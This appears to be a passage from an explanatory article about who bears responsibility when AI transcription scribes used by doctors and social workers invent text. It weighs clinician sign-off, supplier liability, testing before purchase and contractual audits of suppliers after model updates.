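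We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but doctors' worry is understandable. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed that the commission recognised clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI errors. But she was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations on product liability law, which could make developers pay for faults in their software.

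Ada Lovelace Institute researchers warned that social workers could also face "professional or legal repercussions" for a tool's inaccuracies, Professional Social Work Magazine reports. The warning does not describe a documented case. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the researchers also found that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools, and urged regulators and councils to set out who is accountable.

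Employers, however, control how much time social workers have to check the text. One manager in the study wanted to find out whether the tools would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker who made twice as many visits would have twice as many notes in her name to check.

### Should sign-off be enough?

In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance. Most participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting thought underinvesting in health-care AI was a greater risk than using it more widely, as long as safeguards keep pace and people review the notes. They had good evidence that clinicians want the tools. In a Canadian programme that offered free scribe licences, about 90% of clinicians rated the scribe as valuable, about 80% reported a significant drop in mental effort and about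 three-quarters saved time.

These figures measure usefulness, and a doctor can find a scribe very useful without noticing the text it fabricates. A stronger argument against device regulation comes from the national commission itself. Developers update AI models often, and the commission found that current rules make timely updates difficult. If certification took months, clinics could be kept on an older model that fabricates more text than its replacement.

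Those who want more than sign-off rely on the Ontario tests, individual patients' cases and research on how people check automated work. The Royal College of Physicians wants continued oversight and systems to detect harm, and warns that failures now could bring harsher restrictions later. Healthwatch wants clinics to tell patients about the scribe and give them the notes to check, according to The Next Web. Medical Protection argues that whoever can best control the risk should bear responsibility. None of them can cite a measured rate of harm, so the case for strict regulation is also incomplete.

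Medical Protection's principle seems right for text that the recogniser invents. The supplier can test its software on thousands of recordings with known transcripts and count how often it invents text, while a doctor can only check the draft against her memory. The principle works less well for errors the doctor could easily have seen, such as a physical examination recorded in the notes of a telephone call. Suppliers would also probably raise prices if they were fully liable, and small ones might be unable to get insurance.

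Testing before purchase is easier to defend, because it doesn't have to delay adoption much. The Canadian licence programme put suppliers through tests and live demonstrations before clinicians could choose a product. More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks of its launch, and they have since used the scribes in over 11.5 million patient encounters.

Hospitals can also act without new laws. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA ask them to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit suppliers, including when the AI model changes. The contract could require a new count of invented text after every update, and make the supplier pay if the rate exceeds an agreed limit.
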